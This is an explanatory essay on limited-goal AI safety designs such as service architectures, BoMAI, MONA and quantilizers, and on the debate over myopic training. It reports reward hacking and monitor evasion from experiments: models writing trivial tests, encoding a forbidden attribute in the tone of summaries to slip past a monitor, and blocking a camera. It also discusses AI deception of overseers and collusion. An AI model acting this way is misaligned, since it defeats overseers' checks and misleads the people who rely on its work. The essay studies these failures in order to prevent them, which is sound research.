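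A goal learned from many tasks need not have a long horizon either. A system might want the grader's approval in every task but care only about the current task's score while performing it. This short-horizon goal recurs with each task, and it gives the system reason to study the current grader, but not to give up points now to learn about graders it will meet later. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this kind of system, which values approval for its own sake, from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second kind may have an open-ended goal, which would give it much more reason to learn. They cannot distinguish the two with their measurements, because both behave the same way while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of goals that training could favour about equally.

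We also can't simply infer an agent's learned goal from its training tasks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they trained in, and that researchers have lacked a principled way to predict these goals from an agent's training. They studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

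A version of the Horizon Task could help to distinguish these goals. Researchers could tell an agent that an unfamiliar grader will score either its present task alone or that task and five more. They could then let the agent give up some of its present score to find out what the grader rewards. An agent that cares only about its present score would give up the same amount in both cases, while one whose goal extends across tasks would give up more when it expected the grader to score its later tasks too.

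## Whether safe designs can rest on limited goals

If developers could give an agent a goal that was actually limited, not just worded that way in its task, the agent might have little reason to learn, improve itself or prepare for later. It might then be safer than an agent with an open-ended goal, but also much less useful. Several designs are meant to keep the usefulness by limiting what the agent aims at and getting its knowledge or foresight from somewhere else.

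### Services that do not improve themselves

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that a large collection of AI services could do everything people might want from a single all-purpose agent. Sotala (2020) describes a service as a system that does a task with a bounded result, within fixed limits on resources and time. Superintelligent translation would count as a service, even though it requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science.

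Drexler argues that a system can focus safely on one task while knowing a great deal about the world, and that open-ended training can develop skills for bounded tasks. A separate development process supplies the knowledge by pooling the experience of many copies and training the next version on it. No single copy would put in the effort to gain this knowledge, but the developers do, as in the example of the developer who ran one test for a million agents.

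A translation service has very little reason to redesign itself. If its contract ends at noon, a better method found next month won't help it fulfill that contract, and the developers will probably find that method anyway. Drexler concludes that agents that extensively modify themselves would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build.

AI could still improve very quickly under this arrangement. Services can do AI research, and Drexler expects this to lead towards recursive improvement spread across many systems instead of inside one agent. Each job can be bounded, because improving a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. For example, "Cut the translator's errors by 2% by Friday" has a fixed target and deadline. If somebody places the same order every week, errors fall by about 65% in a year, even though no service has a goal that extends beyond that week's deadline.

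The reason to improve world models now lies with whoever places the orders. Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Gwern's argument about tools and agents supports the opposite view, and an investor who wants as much money as possible has an obvious use for a system that also places the orders. That system would have an open-ended task, even if each order were short. Drexler also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and says researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

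### A sealed room with a human mentor

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that collects reward only over a limited period. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

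BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise its total reward in the current episode. An episode can have many steps, so BoMAI has a short horizon but is not strictly myopic. By the time its words can affect anything outside the room, the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards. Taking over the world would therefore not increase that total, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it.

The design has to make up for a weakness that the investment argument predicts. BoMAI has no reason to give up reward now to learn something useful for the next episode. It also plans with its single most probable model, as if that model were certainly right, so it sees no benefit in testing the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues therefore add exploration from outside its goal. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and BoMAI learns from the results. The chance of this is

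probability of exploring = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's probability of exploring tends to zero, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If η is 0.1 per bit, an episode with a probability *p* of exploration removes at least 10*p*² bits of uncertainty on average. If BoMAI starts with 1,000 bits, then on average over the worlds it considers possible, *p* can be 0.5 or more in at most 400 episodes, and 0.1 or more in at most 10,000.

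BoMAI's predictions approach the true probabilities, both for its own way of acting and for the mentor's. It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more, because people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations. If the operator typed in enough data about cancer, BoMAI would learn to predict the effects of treatments, even if the mentor knew little about the disease.

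So BoMAI can safely know a lot about the outside world, as long as it has no use for changing that world and believes that it has none. Suppose it came to think that its reward was the number in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator had typed. It might then trick the operator into starting a process that altered the memory after the door opened. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit its experience equally well.

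Cohen and colleagues favour the harmless belief by penalising each model for the memory it uses during an episode. They multiply the model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory. With β at 0.5, twenty extra units make a model about a million times less probable at the start. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats that world as frozen until the door opens. Assuming this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, they prove that BoMAI's probability of eventually using only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

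The theorem puts no limit on how long "eventually" could take, which is a serious qualification. Nobody could run the algorithm either, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the assumption about memory is modest. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory.

The operator is in the room too, so BoMAI has good reason to study the operator. It gains by giving a convincing answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception safe enough to fix by trial and error. However, if the operator leaves the room and carries out a convincing but mistaken plan, the damage could be large, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from it.

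### Single steps and a far-sighted overseer

Few developers would accept an agent that can only print text in a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a method for agents that act over many steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of rewards that come later. MONA counts only the score for the current step:

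score of an action = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer has to base it on foresight, not on what happened next.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Farquhar and colleagues tried it in three environments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering difficult cases, and rewarded the program for passing the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward and wrote better programs.

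In a loan task, a model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

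The third environment was a simple grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in two. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. If pushing in one box takes 5 steps, the agent earns 0.95. If blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 20, it earns 1.8, so a far-sighted agent should block the camera. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera earned nothing immediately and the overseer gave more approval to the honest route.

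MONA does not depend on keeping the agent ignorant of multi-step cheating. In the coding task, the models tried such cheating under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent choosing a step under MONA has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. In the coding task, for example, it could write a program that looks up the expected answers.

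Approval that depends on real outcomes removes the protection. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. Summaries with a hidden hint about nationality led to better decisions and earned more approval, so the model again learned to write them.

Getting good approval without using outcomes may be hard. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid task with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the original results, ordinarily trained agents cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has few chances to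 cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

### A long plan from a hundred short steps

Suppose a postal service has a hundred days to prepare for a busy season. Each day, an agent can sort letters by hand, which is worth 1, or do a day's work on a sorting machine. The machine takes all hundred days to build and is then worth 1,000. If the agent counts only that day's reward, it sorts by hand every day and produces a total value of 100.

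If an overseer who understands the machine gives each day's work on it an approval of 10, the agent compares 10 with 1 and builds. It makes the same comparison on each of the hundred days, and the service gets its machine. The agent has then carried out a hundred-day plan, even though the finished machine was not part of its goal on any of those days.

The overseer now needs the accurate long-range model. Suppose one wrong piece of work would ruin the machine. If the overseer picks the right piece with probability 0.99 each day for 100 days, the machine works with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a daily probability of 0.999, this rises to about 90%.

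The agent also has to know a lot, because once it works alone after training, it must recognise which piece of work the overseer would have approved. Under the theorem about myopic agents, it needs only a ranking of its possible actions, but this ranking depends on how motors, belts and letters will behave months later. Rewarding an agent one step at a time can therefore still select for knowledge about the distant future.

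The overseer, rather than the agent, now decides when learning is worthwhile. Suppose one floor in five is too weak for such a machine, and testing the floor takes a day. Losing a day is much better than a one in five chance of wasting all hundred days, so an overseer who knows about weak floors should approve of the test. If the overseer never thinks of the floor, the agent will skip the test and start building, even if it knows about weak floors, because testing would lose it a day's approval and the benefit would come on days that do not count. The weak motive to learn makes the agent easier to direct here, but the service may lose its machine.

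### Choosing among ordinary plans

Designers can also limit how hard an agent searches for the best plan without changing its goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

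A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human trader might follow, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. No plan becomes more than 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm that cannot be negative, it follows that

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from an ordinary plan ÷ *q*

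If one ordinary plan in a million causes a crash and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. A maximiser would always cause a crash if the most profitable plan involved one.

Suppose the plans earn between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. A random plan earns 50 on average, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 earns 95, and one with *q* at 0.01 earns 99.5. Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore gains 4.5 points but multiplies the permitted harm by ten. With *q* at 0.01, the guarantee is useless if an ordinary plan already has a one in a hundred chance of disaster, because the formula then sets the limit at 100%. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose *q* and to find the right range of plans to start from.

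Knowledge is worth nearly as much to a quantilizer as to a maximiser. If neither could tell the plans apart, both would earn 50. Perfect knowledge of the plans would add 50 to the maximiser's earnings and 49.5 to those of a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01. But the quantilizer's design limits what it will do to get that knowledge. If one ordinary trader in 10,000 would break into a company's files before trading, this quantilizer would do so at most 1% of the time.

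Choosing each action separately can destroy this guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and an ordinary trader takes each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. An agent that picks a complete plan with *q* at 0.1 can raise this to at most one in a billion. But if it picks each action separately with *q* at 0.1, and the harmful action ranks in the best tenth each time, it is certain to take all ten and cause the disaster.

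An aspiration-based agent instead tries to make its expected result equal a target, without exceeding it. If the target is 60 and its two plans are worth 40 and 90, the agent can follow the better one with probability 0.4, since (0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 90) = 60. It has reason to check its estimates, because if the better plan were really worth 120, it would get 72 on average and overshoot. It has no reason to search for a plan worth 1,000, because it can already hit its target. But the target does not make the plans safe. An agent that mixes plans this way would follow the one worth 90 40% of the time even if that plan were dangerous.

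### The dispute over myopic training

MONA revived a proposal that alignment researchers had debated for years. In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that training agents on one step at a time would make them much less capable without a clear gain in safety. An overseer can easily see who won a game of Go, but has to understand individual moves before approving them. Ngo thought this approach would have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, by years or decades.

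Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say MONA would struggle to produce a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA can find the best policy if the approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as copying an expert if approval is based on how well that expert could expect to do. Neither result helps when no overseer can see why a good move is good. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for present ones.

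Ngo's objection about safety was that training on single steps need not produce an agent that thinks in single steps. He pointed out that one can turn any approval function *M* into an ordinary reward *R*:

*R* = *M*(this action) − γ × *M*(best action at the next step)

In the postal example, on any day but the last and with γ at 0.9, building scores 10 and sorting by hand scores 1, so the rewards are 10 − 9 = 1 and 1 − 9 = −8. A far-sighted agent adds 0.9 × 10 for the next day, so it values the two actions at 10 and 1, as the myopic agent did. Both agents therefore make the same choices, and the same knowledge of the future helps them do so.

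The equivalence is sound, but it does not make MONA pointless. In the experiments, ordinary training added up the rewards for each step without subtracting the next step's approval, so an agent could gain by making later rewards easier to earn, as the model did with its trivial tests. Ngo's conversion removes that gain. The protection comes from having the overseer make the long-range estimates, and training on single steps is a simple way to ensure this.

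Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, made a related reply at the time. He agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he argued that small errors in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophe worthwhile for the agent, whereas a reward based on a person's approval would favour one only if that person approved of the steps towards it. For example, a reward for collecting berries might favour taking over the world to collect more, but an overseer who saw the agent attempting this would disapprove.

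Ngo doubted that overseers could be both competent and hard to fool. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and a sufficiently detailed prediction would contain the propaganda. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats this as a trade-off in which an overseer who sees less of the plan is harder to manipulate but worse at judging its consequences.

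Evan Hubinger was more interested in making an agent's thinking short-sighted than its training. He hoped this would prevent the agent from deceiving its developers now in order to act freely later. He suggested training a system to imitate an overseer. The system could do well at long tasks because the overseer does, but nobody would score it on the consequences of its actions, so it would gain nothing by manipulating anyone. Ngo granted that imitation might avoid his objection about manipulation, but doubted that it could compete with other methods.

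The MONA experiments support Shah's side on one point, since the same imperfect rewards led to cheating under ordinary training but not under MONA. They do not establish what kind of thinking the training produced, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and a model could pass both without being generally indifferent to the future.

### Whether the goal stays short

Training can produce a goal other than the intended one, as it may have done when agents learned to care about graders in general. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways in which a system could come to care about later episodes. It might imitate people, who care about the future. Far-sighted goals might be easier for training to find, or a second layer of training might select for them. The system might trade with other AI models, or might do better in training because it was far-sighted and hid this. Finally,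 its training objective might depend on estimates of later consequences, as MONA's approval does. Carlsmith similarly warns that using short episodes to teach long-term planning makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely.

Even an agent that cares only about the present might act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 now and takes 10 from it in the next episode. An agent with no concern for the next episode should press it. But if the agent expects its earlier self to have reasoned exactly as it does, it can infer that its earlier self made the same choice it makes now. Pressing would then imply that it has already lost 10, for a total of −9, while refraining would imply a total of 0.

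Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. If the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at should not press it when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that cannot reason in these ways, and mentions planning with a single model, as BoMAI does, as one possible method. Such an agent would have to be very capable in general but reliably unable to reason well about a few questions, and may be as hard to build as one with safe goals.

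A short-horizon goal can also change after developers release a system. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that systems that want to score well on their current task are safer in several ways than systems with a long-term plan. Developers can often satisfy them with few resources, and one copy may report another to improve its own score. They also cannot wait years for a good moment to misbehave, so people are likely to notice misbehavior early. But copies that share a memory can influence one another, and a single copy with an ambitious goal might spread it to the others. If each of a million copies independently has a one in a million chance of acquiring such a goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

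Redwood Research also describes a problem similar to that of the untested floor. An agent that cares only about its present score has reason to do well only where somebody might check. Developers can measure whether a new AI model performs better, but they often cannot tell whether safety research is right. Such agents could therefore speed up AI development while producing safety research that only looks convincing.

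### Harm in a single step, and harm from many agents

A short horizon protects people only if an agent cannot do much damage within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step safely smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable harm, and admit that for a strongly superhuman system such steps might have to be very small. A step's length in seconds is a poor guide to the harm it could do, because an agent could write and start a program in one step and the program could run for a year.

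Developers also cannot rely on lengthening an agent's horizon gradually and stopping when it becomes dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They expect longer horizons to generally increase both capability and cheating, but they cannot prove that either will increase steadily. An agent may also learn the first part of a long trick because that part happens to score well by itself.

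Many short-sighted agents might also achieve together what none would attempt alone. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it. An experiment in an appendix to *MONA* is consistent with this. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both would have gained if whichever valued an item more had bought it for a penny. During ordinary training they tried several signals, including codes in the bids, but always went back to competing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to problems with the training, so the result is inconclusive.

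The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence on the other side, because limiting each agent's task did not limit what the group tried to learn. Developers who rely on services would also have to limit the channels between those services.

### What happens if the motive to learn is strong

Not all of these designs depend on limited goals weakening an agent's reason to learn. A quantilizer's guarantee holds for any goal, including an open-ended one, because the design restricts how far the agent departs from ordinary behaviour.

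BoMAI and MONA can still work if the agent has a strong reason to know whatever helps it now. A BoMAI that learned everything about medicine during an episode would give better answers, and a MONA agent that understood sorting machines perfectly would build a better one. Both designs fail if the agent is willing to give up present reward for knowledge that it can use only later. Such an agent would have to care about later rewards, so it could also gain by blocking a camera or arranging for someone outside the room to alter its memory. Both designs therefore rely on the narrowest form of the investment argument, that an agent has no reason to make sacrifices for benefits that don't count toward its goal.

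Drexler's services depend more on the broader claim. Like the paperclip agent, a translator could have reason to keep seeking slightly more certainty, and so more data or more computers. Supplying most of the useful knowledge in advance would weaken that reason but not remove it, so the developers also have to enforce the budget. If they do, the translator will have to deliver its work by the deadline even when more study would improve it.
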